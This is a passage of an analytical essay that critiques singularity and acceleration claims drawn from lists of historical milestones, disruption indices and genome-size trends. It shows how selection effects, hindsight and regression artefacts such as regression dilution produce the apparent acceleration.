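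The same problem affects Korotayev's later paper, *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024). It applied the same method to the early universe, where the phases after the Big Bang get progressively longer, and obtained an R² of 0.999996. Most of these phases lasted far longer than everything before them combined, so the length of a phase nearly equals the age of the universe at its end. Korotayev dated each phase by its midpoint, when the universe's age was about half the phase's length, so the fitted constant had to be near 0.5. It was 0.549. The paper acknowledges that the correlation "seems too good" and that it follows from the kind of data and the definition of the rate, but its abstract still presents the two curves as a "perfect symmetry" between cosmic and earthly evolution.

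The high R² adds little once a list is log-uniform, so the real question is why such lists are log-uniform.

### A similar artefact in biology

Biologists have puzzled for decades over a related pattern in rates of evolution, which they calculate by dividing an amount of change, such as a difference in body size, by the time it took. Rates measured over short intervals are nearly always much higher than rates measured over long ones, whether the data are fossils, DNA or counts of species. Some biologists have taken this as a sign that evolution works differently on different timescales.

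The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich pointed out a simpler possibility in 1983. If the amount of change does not depend on the interval, the rate still falls as the interval grows, because the interval is in the denominator. The slope on a log-log plot is then exactly −1. In *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001), he recommended expressing rates per generation.

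In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) traced much of the pattern to measurement error. Suppose a researcher misjudges the difference between two skeletons by one centimetre. If the skeletons are ten years apart, the error adds a false rate of one millimetre per year. If they are a thousand years apart, it adds a hundredth of a millimetre per year. Errors that don't depend on time therefore produce a hyperbola when plotted as rates.

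To test this, they shuffled the amounts of change in five published datasets, so that a summer's change in water fleas might be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. The largest dataset had 5,886 observations of body size. A model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the rates. Models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% of that variation on average, although shuffling had destroyed any real link between change and time. As a control, they simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees with a constant rate and no measurement error, and found no hyperbola until they shuffled those data too.

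De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six datasets and found that time alone explained over 99% of the variation in rate–time relationships. They recommend plotting accumulated change against time, because time then appears on only one axis.

The parallel with milestones is close but inexact. Biologists plot the rate against the interval itself, which builds in the bias. Korotayev plots it against the age of the event, so the artefact appears only if gaps are proportional to ages. Biologists can also go back to their measurements of body size to check how much changed, but a milestone list has no such measurements because it counts every gap as one unit of change.

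### Why the date falls near the present

The fitted date has to be later than the last event on the list, but not much later. Panov's last gap is the 41 years from 1950 to 1991. If the singularity date were 2200, that gap would be only 16% of the time left in 1950, while the earlier gaps average about 60%, and the line would bend at its recent end. To keep the line straight, the date has to make the last few gaps about the same share of the time left as the others. With Korotayev's constant, the last gap alone gives 1950 + 1.886 × 41, or 2027.

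A log-uniform list carried up to the present ends with gaps of a few decades, so it gives a date within a few decades of the time of writing, as with Franklin in Kelly's example from The Technium. Panov submitted his English paper in September 2004, and his best estimate was 2004. Korotayev recounts that the historian Henry Adams made two such calculations in 1909. One gave 1921, which fits this reasoning, but the other gave 2025.

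The date also depends on the method. Panov fitted the ages of his events against their position in the list, while Korotayev fitted rates against ages, and they got dates 23 years apart. Taken literally, Panov's formula predicted infinitely many revolutions by 2004, give or take fifteen years, so it has already failed. Korotayev's first equation would put the milestones after the Internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, followed by infinitely many more before 2029.

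Korotayev interprets the singularity date as a sign of a turning point, after which change slows down, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. World population also followed a hyperbola with an end date of about 2027, but it began to fall away from the curve in the early 1970s, and he expects milestones to do the same. Panov, LePoire and colleagues likewise argue in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* that nothing can reach the singularity, so the mode of evolution has to change as the date approaches.

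The trend must stop following the curve at some point but, as with Modis's forecast, that doesn't imply a slowdown. The lists show no sign of one, because the last gap on each is the shortest. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic data.

### What the agreement between the lists shows

Korotayev was struck that all three fitted numbers nearly match across the two lists. However, the exponent is 1 for any list of events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline. The constant is between 1.5 and 2 when each event is two to three times as old as the next, and the date falls near the time of compilation, shortly after 2000 for both lists. The numbers therefore match because both men spread twenty to thirty events fairly evenly over a logarithmic timeline that ends in the present.

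The two lists agree despite using different events, but this isn't evidence that the pace of history really has risen in this way, because the match is equally likely if the compilers simply shared a habit of spacing events like this. If the pace has risen, any two fair samples of great events should agree. With a shared habit, the lists should agree whatever happened in history.

A third list shows how easily the compiler's choices can produce such spacing. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire dates eighteen transitions to 15 billion, 5 billion, 1.5 billion and 500 million years ago, and so on down to 150 and 50 years ago. Successive dates differ by a factor of about three, and he presents the list as one possible way to organise the past. A hyperbola fitted to these dates would have an R² above 0.9999, because he rounded them to a geometric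 series.

Korotayev also argues that the pattern is real, at least for the human period. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, about the same factor by which the gaps shrank. Korotayev takes this as evidence of one underlying process, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions support more people. That may be true, but the factors would match anyway. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before 2027, it grows r-fold whenever the time left shrinks by a factor of r. Any log-uniform list with the same end date would therefore show the same match, even if it were made up of trivial events.

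The absence of shared sources is also weaker evidence than it looks. Panov didn't copy from Modis, but he took the dates for the human part of his list from two Russian scholars, Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had already divided the past into ever shorter periods. By Panov's own account, Diakonov had written that history was accelerating towards a singularity in the near future, and Kapitza had proposed that each period was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the last. Panov's factor of 2.67 falls within Kapitza's range.

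## Whether lists of great events record history or the historian

Modis and Panov may have arrived at similar spacing because the events of history followed that pattern, or because people who write about the past tend to space events that way. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the second possibility about his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He matched the great developments of the last 40,000 years to a series of dates, each half as far from 2040 as the one before, and measured the distances in lifetimes of 80 years.

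| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Developments |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Farming, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Sumer, Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
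| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Left open |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. For the 1400 entry that is 64 years either way, yet the entry includes the Mongol empire, mostly built in the thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. Most entries also combine several developments, which makes a match easy. The dates halfway between his on a logarithmic scale would be just as easy to fill. Between 1400 and 1720 the halfway date is 1587, close to Galileo and Kepler. The next two are 1814, close to vaccination and the first steam railways, and 1927, close to quantum mechanics and penicillin.

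Schmidhuber found the same halving in the history of computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable machine came two centuries later, the first working programmable computers a century after that, and the Web half a century later, in 1990. If the pattern held, the next radical change was due by 2015, and the remaining ones would converge between 2030 and 2040. Schmidhuber expected some computers to match the brain's raw computing power by 2015, but he didn't say what the breakthrough would be. It could be the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s, though arguably nothing on the scale of the Web happened.

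### Schmidhuber's doubts about his own list

Schmidhuber tells readers to be skeptical of the list. He wanted to witness the point of convergence, which he calls Omega, but he was born in 1963 and didn't expect to live long past 2040. He admits that this may have led him to notice patterns that suited his wishes and ignore others. He suspects that Kurzweil's fifteen lists share a bias too, because their compilers were all contemporaries.

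His example is a historian writing in 1525. Printing had reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the next ones would be 12, 6 and 3 years, and history would converge in about 1540. The historian could have supported this forecast with other recent events that seemed important then but that most people have since forgotten.

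Schmidhuber then suggests that, as a general rule, individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length going back in time. For example, the period from four to eight lifetimes ago would get about as much space in the history books as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long. The resulting list would be log-uniform, and so produce Korotayev's hyperbola, even if great events happened at a steady rate.

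Schmidhuber's updated version (2012) kept both the pattern and the question about memory. In a comment printed with it, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called the AI advances he listed "tendentiously picked" to match the kind of AI he worked on.

### What fading memory can explain

If the memory hypothesis is right, people in every age should see change speeding up towards their own time, and the date of convergence should move forward as time passes. Old chronologies whose events don't become more closely spaced towards the compiler's own time would count against it. So would modern lists that still include many closely spaced events from a remote period, or accelerating growth in a quantity that can be measured without judging what is important.

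Henry Adams's date of 1921 fits this prediction, but his date of 2025 doesn't. Some evidence also suggests that people overrate the speed of change in their own time. *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley, 2021) lists best-sellers that announce an age of rapid change, from *Future Shock* in 1970 to *The Great Acceleration* in 2017. It then compares a wide range of American social indicators over a century and concludes, tentatively, that social change was slower in 1970–2020 than in 1920–1970. According to a summary in The Good Men Project, the only indicator that has accelerated rapidly since the 1970s is the imprisonment rate.

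But some observers have seen no acceleration towards their own time. As Kavanagh and colleagues recount, the management writer Peter Drucker argued in 1969 that most of the inventions behind modern industry dated from the fifty years before the end of the First World War, and that technology had been relatively stable since. In 1979 the economist Gerhard Mensch described the mid-1970s as a "stalemate in technology". Their views show that people don't always find their own period the most eventful, but they don't refute Schmidhuber's rule, because neither man was compiling a list that reached back to the Stone Age.

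The physical loss of evidence is a separate source of bias, because erosion, decay and later building destroy fossils and ancient sites and make the distant past look emptier than it was. Loss at a steady rate could thin out the early part of Schmidhuber's list, but it couldn't make the last few centuries look so crowded. If half of all traces disappeared every 5,000 years, only one in 256 would survive from 40,000 years ago, but 93% would survive from 500 years ago and 97% from 250 years ago. If events happened at a steady rate, the share that people remember would have to halve with every doubling of age, from decades to tens of thousands of years, to produce his spacing. Schmidhuber offers no data to show that memory works like this.

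Memory also can't explain why the growth of measured quantities has sped up. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) gives a world population of 1.625 billion in 1900 and 6.12 billion in 2000, an average growth rate of 1.3% a year. If population had always grown at that rate, the people alive in 1900 would have descended from a single couple living in about 350 CE. Income per person rose from $850 to $8,175 over the same century, in 2000 prices. If it had always grown that fast, the average person in 1700 would have lived on about $9 a year. Both quantities must have grown much more slowly for most of history, so at least some of the acceleration is real. This doesn't show which curve they followed or whether the acceleration will continue. As Huebner notes, the growth rate of world population peaked in 1963 and has fallen since.

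### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner, who developed navigation technology for the US Navy, used a list of historical events to argue that innovation was in decline. He started with 8,583 events in a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans and kept the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events in each year by world population. The resulting rate rose to a peak in the decade around 1845 and fell through the twentieth century. The twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population had grown by a larger factor.

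Huebner reasoned that if technology has no limit, innovation per person should rise exponentially, because people can build on more and more earlier inventions. If there is a limit, it should follow a bell curve and peak halfway there. He fitted a modified bell curve to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

r = k₁Pᵇ exp{−k₃[Pᵇ(t − μ)]²}

Here r is the number of innovations per billion people per year, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The fitted constants were k₁ = 15.11, b = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. Population growth makes the bell taller and narrower over time, which moves the peak from 1832 to 1873. Huebner added up all past and future innovations under the curve and calculated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He expected the rate per person to drop in 2024 below the highest rate of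 the Dark Ages.

Huebner's limit on technology is a number of entries in a book. If 7,198 events took technology from about 2% of the limit to 85%, the limit is roughly 8,700 events, which leaves about 1,300 for the future. Only a new edition of the book that applied the same standards could test this. Huebner also assumed the bell shape and compared it with unlimited exponential growth, but innovation per person could fall for many reasons even if technology had no ceiling.

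Dividing by population changes the result completely, as his own equation shows. The first three columns of figures below come from that equation and approximate populations. The last column shows how many events per year a log-uniform list compiled in 2004 would contain if it matched Huebner's curve in 1873.

| Year | People (billions) | Events per billion people | Total events | Total in a log-uniform list |
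|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1453 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1 | 5 |
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 | 50 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 40 | 195 |

Between 1873 and 1990, the rate of innovation per person halved while the total rate nearly doubled. The total is the relevant figure for the argument from acceleration, which is about how fast the world changes rather than how productive the average person is. The fall in innovation per person also fits Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find.

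The last column tests the memory hypothesis. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the number of events per year should have risen ninefold between 1873 and 1990, but on Huebner's curve it only doubled. So a chronology with thousands of entries lacks the crowding that memory is supposed to produce in recent years, where it should be strongest. Huebner also mentions a peak in ancient times, before the Dark Ages, which steady forgetting wouldn't explain.

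This doesn't rule out recency bias in the shorter lists, whose compilers had to decide how to spread twenty or thirty events over billions of years. It also doesn't show that great events stopped accelerating after 1873, because a book has limited space and its compilers may become more selective as more happens. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner says that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper, but they are also what recency bias would produce, since a compiler in 2100 would probably keep only one or two of them.

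### The replies to Huebner

Huebner's critics attacked his choice of events and his division by population. According to Kavanagh and colleagues, John Smart, Theodore Modis and Joseph Coates replied that nobody can measure innovation objectively over such periods and that adjusting for population had distorted the result. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) argued that innovators make up a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate of innovation per person can fall even though each innovator is as productive as ever, because most population growth happened in poor countries where few people had the means to invent.

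Huebner had anticipated this objection. He also divided American patents granted to US residents by the US population, and found that the rate peaked in 1916 and declined overall afterwards, with an upswing in the 1990s. But that series doesn't look much like a bell curve. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, the rate had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of its 1915 level by 1999. Smart looked up newer data and found it back at 95% of its 1914 peak, according to a passage quoted in the MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005). Patent counts are a poor measure over such long periods because patent law changes, but the recovery undermines Huebner's use of them as support for an approaching limit.

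Smart also suggested that innovation may have become harder to see, because people with adequate housing and transport turn to things like entertainment, status and social life, where new inventions are harder to count. This could be true, but it is hard to test because it would account for any shortage of visible inventions.

The choice of book seems to matter less than the critics thought. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that in 2012 Michael Woodley compared Huebner's rates with numbers from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. The correlation with an index from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science was 0.853. Huebner's decline is therefore not peculiar to Bunch and Hellemans's list. But Murray and Asimov also wrote in the late twentieth century or just after it, and they may have shared a view of which discoveries count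 as great.

A *New Scientist* article quoted in Nova's *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) placed Modis's forecast of a slow decline midway between Huebner's warning and Kurzweil's singularity. In the same article, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler preferred to track measured capabilities. Tracking capabilities avoids the need to decide which inventions were great, though someone still has to choose the capabilities.

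### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

A more recent version of the decline argument replaces the historian's judgement with citation counts. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become less disruptive. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents across six decades, according to the University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. For each one they counted the later works, over the next five years, that cited it but none of its references (F), cited both (B), or cited its references but not the work itself (R):

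CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

The score is 1 if everyone who cites the work leaves out its sources, as if it had made the older research obsolete, and −1 if everyone cites the sources too. If ten later works cite only the work, four cite it with its sources, and six cite only the sources, the score is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3. The average score fell steeply after the middle of the twentieth century.

If a paper has no recorded references, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the original data. A bug in plotting software had hidden them from Park's histograms, but they still counted towards the averages. Without them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially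 for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such entries had become rarer over time, so part of the apparent decline came from better record-keeping. The missing references made the past look more revolutionary than it was, which is the opposite of the effect Schmidhuber worried lost records would have.

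*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026 under a milder title, in which artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. It appeared with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk, first released as the preprint *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Using the critics' preferred database and leaving out works without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. It also fell significantly when they applied the critics' statistical model to the original data, a decline they say is about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched sample wasn't research, and that the critics' data included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books.

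That is an embarrassing flaw in the critics' database, but it doesn't refute their main finding, since the 972,161 papers came from Park's own data. The critics' test also has a weakness, because for those papers they removed every perfect score, including any that belonged to genuinely disruptive work. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, told Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the critique doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking, only that the original study isn't a reliable basis for concluding which way science is heading.

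Other critics doubt the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls automatically as research output grows. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their later reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether as a measure of innovation.

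On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors. The studies are far from independent, since at least twenty use the Microsoft Academic Graph and seven more use SciSciNet, a database derived from it. The better evidence comes from the few that don't use citations, including studies of patent texts, car models and Brazilian forró music. There are exceptions, such as AI research, where one study found that disruptiveness rose after 2014. Overall, the evidence makes some decline in the average likely, though probably a smaller one than the 2023 paper reported.

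Even a real decline in the average wouldn't mean that breakthroughs had become rarer. One study in the inventory found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. As with Huebner's rate per person, the average can fall because the total number of papers or patents grows faster than the number of disruptive ones. But a steady number of highly disruptive papers each year isn't evidence of acceleration either, especially since the scientific workforce has grown many times larger.

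## Genome size and trends in biological complexity

Biologists can count the letters in a genome, an organism's complete DNA, without first deciding which events in the history of life were most important. Sharov (2006) used such counts in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* to argue that biological complexity has grown at a steady percentage rate since the first cells.

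Total DNA is a poor measure of complexity, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do. Sharov counted only functional, non-redundant DNA, a definition he took from Chris Adami and colleagues. His whole argument depends on five data points, with lengths measured in base pairs, the letters of DNA.

| Group | Billion years ago | Genome used | Functional length |
|---|---|---|---|
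| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 | Smallest known | 500,000 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | About 2 | Smallest known | 2.9 million |
| Worms | 1 | 75% of a roundworm's 97 million | 73 million |
| Fish | 0.5 | A third of a pufferfish's 400 million | 133 million |
| Mammals | About 0.125 | 15% of 3.2 billion | 480 million |

On a semi-log plot the points lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.97 and a 7.8-fold increase every billion years. Sharov extended the line back, and it reached a genome of one base pair about ten billion years ago. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, so he proposed that life began elsewhere and arrived as spores, an idea called panspermia. Panov's scaling law had led to much the same conclusion.

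*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) puts the origin of life at 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago and the doubling time at 376 million years, although the slope published in 2006 implies about 340 million. Sharov got the margin of 2.5 billion years by moving the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and a factor of two in size, so it isn't a statistical confidence interval.

Taken at face value, this trend gives little support to the argument from acceleration. The growth is exponential, so it has no singularity date, and the next doubling would take more than 300 million years. Sharov and Gordon suspect that growth was somewhat faster than exponential, because genomes seem to have grown more slowly in bacteria than in eukaryotes. They say that allowing for this would push the origin of life back towards the beginning of the universe, but at the rate they give for bacteria, one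 doubling every 756 million years, the first base pair would date from about 18 billion years ago, four billion years before the Big Bang.

### Five lineages and one long extrapolation

Sharov chose the five groups to follow what he called the "best performing groups", so he left out plants, whose functional genomes have grown more slowly and contain many duplicates. Flowering plants appeared at about the same time as mammals, but the flowering plant he cites has a functional genome only a third as long as that of mammals. For the two oldest points he used the smallest genomes found in organisms alive today, reasoning that most modern microbes have longer genomes than their early ancestors had.

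Choosing small genomes for the start of the line and large ones for the end makes it steeper. Sharov points out that this is the cautious choice for his purpose, since a steeper line gives a later origin of life. But it also means that some of the trend comes from how the genomes were chosen. The longest bacterial genome he cites has 13 million base pairs, over four times as many as the eukaryote genome he uses.

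The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, considers the selection a fatal flaw. He follows the biologist PZ Myers in arguing that including plants and fungi would disrupt the trend. That objection now looks too strong. Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, plotted 25,987 genomes, including those of plants, fungi and algae, and found a slope close to Sharov's. Juckett used total DNA and averaged it within each group, which hides much of the variation, but the upward trend doesn't seem to depend on leaving plants out.

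Despite the larger sample, the regression has only thirteen dates, many of them for related groups. The genomes belong to twelve groups, and bacteria account for 21,318 of them. The thirteenth point is an artificial minimal cell, which Juckett placed four billion years ago as a stand-in for early life. Juckett also extrapolated six other measures, such as cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell, and the average estimated origin was 8.6 billion years ago. The seven results aren't independent, because they rely on the same few dates and on the assumption that complexity grew at one rate from the earliest chemistry onwards. Juckett states this assumption and calls the analysis speculative.

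That assumption is the weak point, because Sharov's data cover about three powers of ten in genome size and he extrapolated back through almost six more. On his line, the leading genome already had about 43,000 base pairs when the Earth formed. If life began on Earth, genomes must have grown from almost nothing to 500,000 base pairs within about a billion years, and then grown far more slowly.

*Biology Direct* printed its reviewers' reports with Sharov's paper. Eugene Koonin thought that complexity rose explosively at first, stayed level while all life was prokaryotic, and rose again with the first eukaryotes. He objected that Sharov represented the prokaryotes with one point, although they were the only life on Earth for one and a half to two billion years, and that there is no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time. Sharov replied that there was no evidence of an early burst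 either. Sharov is right about that, but the burden of proof is on the person who extrapolates. Arcady Mushegian agreed with Sharov that early life seems to have had very little time to become complex, but saw no striking argument for panspermia.

Adami, whose definition Sharov had used, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that his own marathon times had fallen along a fairly straight line over four races, but that he wasn't foolish enough to predict when he would break the speed of sound. He also argued that life can't have started from a few letters of DNA. Genome size must have jumped from nothing to some minimum, and the estimated date of life's origin depends on how big that jump was.

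The comparison with computer chips also fails here. Sharov and Gordon liken their trend to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Juckett extended that trend back to a single transistor and reached 1949, close to when the transistor was invented. The extrapolation works because a single transistor is already a useful device. Nobody has shown that a single base pair, or anything equivalent to it, could start evolution. Sharov and Gordon think that simpler molecules could have done so, which is possible, but the genome data provide no evidence either way.

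### What errors in the dates do to the line

Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact. In *Earth before life*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) reanalysed the five points and allowed for errors in the dates. Such errors spread the points sideways and flatten the fitted line, an effect called regression dilution. A flatter line reaches one base pair at an earlier date, so the estimated origin is too early.

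The correction is to multiply the slope by

λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

where σ_w is the typical error in a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. Marzban and colleagues put the spread at 1.36 billion years. They judged the dating errors to range from about 100 million years for mammals to perhaps a billion for prokaryotes, and used 500 million as a rough average. This gives a λ of about 1.14, and the corrected line reaches one base pair 8.5 billion years ago, compared with about 9.5 billion in their uncorrected fit.

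The correction alone therefore doesn't move the estimated origin of life to after Earth formed. That would require a λ of 2.7, which by the same formula means a typical dating error of about 1.8 billion years. Errors that large are hard to believe, since the five dates span only 3.4 billion years.

Marzban and colleagues relied instead on the uncertainty around the line. A confidence interval gives a range for the average genome size at a given date, which is what the line estimates. The procedure for a 95% confidence interval captures the true average in 95% of repeated studies. A prediction interval gives a range for a single new case, and is wider because individual cases also scatter around the average. Both intervals widen away from the middle of the data, so they are widest at the early date Sharov was trying to estimate.

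Marzban and colleagues used prediction intervals, but report that confidence intervals lead to similar conclusions. If the dates are exact, the 95% prediction interval includes origins as recent as seven billion years ago. With λ at 1.14, it extends to 4.5 billion years ago, so the data are consistent with an origin on Earth.

They are only just consistent, and the interval is so wide that it excludes very little. The same interval allows a present-day genome of 100,000 base pairs, nearly 5,000 times shorter than the figure for mammals. Marzban and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that one cannot treat the middle of such an interval as more likely than its edge. One of their reviewers, Yuri Wolf, found this argument superficial and said a full comparison of 4.5 with 8.5 billion years would be interesting. That seems fair, since the corrected line through 8.5 billion fits the points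 better. Wolf valued the paper mainly as a tutorial on regression. The other published review, by Peter Gogarten, held that the wide intervals further weakened Sharov's analysis.

Neither kind of interval accounts for the possibility that the growth rate was different before the first data point. Koonin's objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the early date than the statistical uncertainty is.

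### Passive and driven trends

Even if the largest genomes really have grown over time, that doesn't require any tendency towards complexity. Pigliucci cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that life had to start simple, next to a "left wall", the minimum complexity that a living thing can have. Random change could therefore only lead away from the wall.

*Evolutionary Trends*, a review by the biologist T. Ryan Gregory, gives Daniel McShea's standard terms. A trend is passive if the forces on different lineages push in different directions, and driven if they mostly push the same way.

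Suppose 64 lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible. At each step, a lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. The table shows the expected number of lineages at each level.

| Level | Start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
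| 3 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average level | 1 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The highest level rises from 1 to 7 and the average more than doubles, although nothing favours complexity. The most common level is still the lowest. If each level stands for a doubling of genome size, the maximum genome size grows 64-fold, and plotting only the maximum on a semi-log plot gives a straight line. With a fixed number of lineages, the highest level would rise more slowly in a longer run, so steady exponential growth over billions of years would need something more, such as a growing number of lineages.

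Because Sharov follows only the best performers, his plot can't distinguish the two kinds of trend. He does give reasons to expect a driven one. For example, large genomes contain more genes to duplicate, and a gene that improves the copying of DNA helps all the others. But testing these mechanisms requires evidence from ordinary lineages as well as from the best performers.

One such test, explained in *Evolutionary Trends*, is whether the minimum rises. In a passive trend, the simplest members of a group stay where they began, while in a driven trend the minimum rises too. In the example, a three-in-four chance of moving up would leave only about four lineages at the bottom after six steps, instead of twenty. Life as a whole looks passive by this test, because bacteria are still abundant and some have very small genomes. The test can mislead, though, since the minimum also rises if simpler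 groups happen to die out.

A better test compares ancestors with their descendants, starting from species of intermediate complexity. Descendants of a species at the wall will probably be more complex under either hypothesis, so they provide no evidence. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, split observed trends, such as changes in the body size of fossil rodents, into a passive and a driven part. The two can coexist, because a trend may be driven within each lineage but passive overall, or the reverse.

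The conference abstract *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* reports a direct test on groups that had undergone changes in hierarchical structure, such as the step from single cells to many-celled bodies. Most analyses could not reject equal rates of increase and decrease, and several groups leaned towards decrease. This doesn't prove that the rates are equal, but it gives no support to a general drive towards increase. The answer may also depend on how complexity is measured. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, distinguishes four independent types of complexity and calls the best-known evidence for an increase "highly impressionistic".

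### Looking back along one lineage

One of the 64 lineages in the example reached level 7 by moving up six times in a row. A history of that lineage alone would record six advances and no setbacks, which would look like steady progress. But each move was a coin toss, and a historian would know to follow that lineage only because of how the tosses came out.

Each entry in Sharov's sequence of prokaryotes, eukaryotes, worms, fish and mammals stands for a stage on the way to humans, as do most biological entries in Kurzweil's and Modis's lists. The sequence has no entries for lineages that became simpler. Sharov's smallest genomes come from parasites, and he notes that parasitism may have shortened them. Some of his evidence for early simplicity may therefore come from organisms that lost complexity later.

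The choice of lineage affects both the spacing of events and their direction. The dates Sharov and Juckett give are enough to make a similar list for an oak tree.

| Line to humans | Billion years ago | Gap | Line to an oak | Billion years ago | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 3.5 | 1.45 | Prokaryotes | 3.5 | 1.45 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.05 | 1.05 | Eukaryotes | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| Worms | 1 | 0.5 | Green algae | 1.1 | 0.63 |
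| Fish | 0.5 | 0.38 | Land plants | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Mammals | 0.125 | – | Flowering plants | 0.125 | – |

The gaps shrink in both lists, but nobody infers that oaks are close to a radical change. A defender could reply that evolution sped up in both lines. The gaps could also shrink because people divide a lineage more finely as it approaches the species they are interested in. They separate mammals from primates and primates from apes, but count two billion years of microbes as one stage. Either way, shrinking gaps along a line of descent aren't a special sign that technology is about to take off.

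### The hard-steps model

A stricter form of hindsight applies here, because only planets where evolution produced observers have anyone to study their history. The physicist Brandon Carter built a model on this fact in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was about five billion years old, roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion. He knew of no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the Sun's lifetime.

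If intelligent observers typically evolve much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If they typically take about as long, the match between the two timescales is a coincidence. Carter preferred the third option, that observers typically take far longer to evolve. Most planets would then never produce them, and the few that did would tend to do so late in their stars' lives.

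A hard step, in this model, is one that evolution needed on the way to observers but would probably not complete in the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, shows that if n such steps do all happen, in order, within a window of length T, the average date of step number r is

rT/(n + 1)

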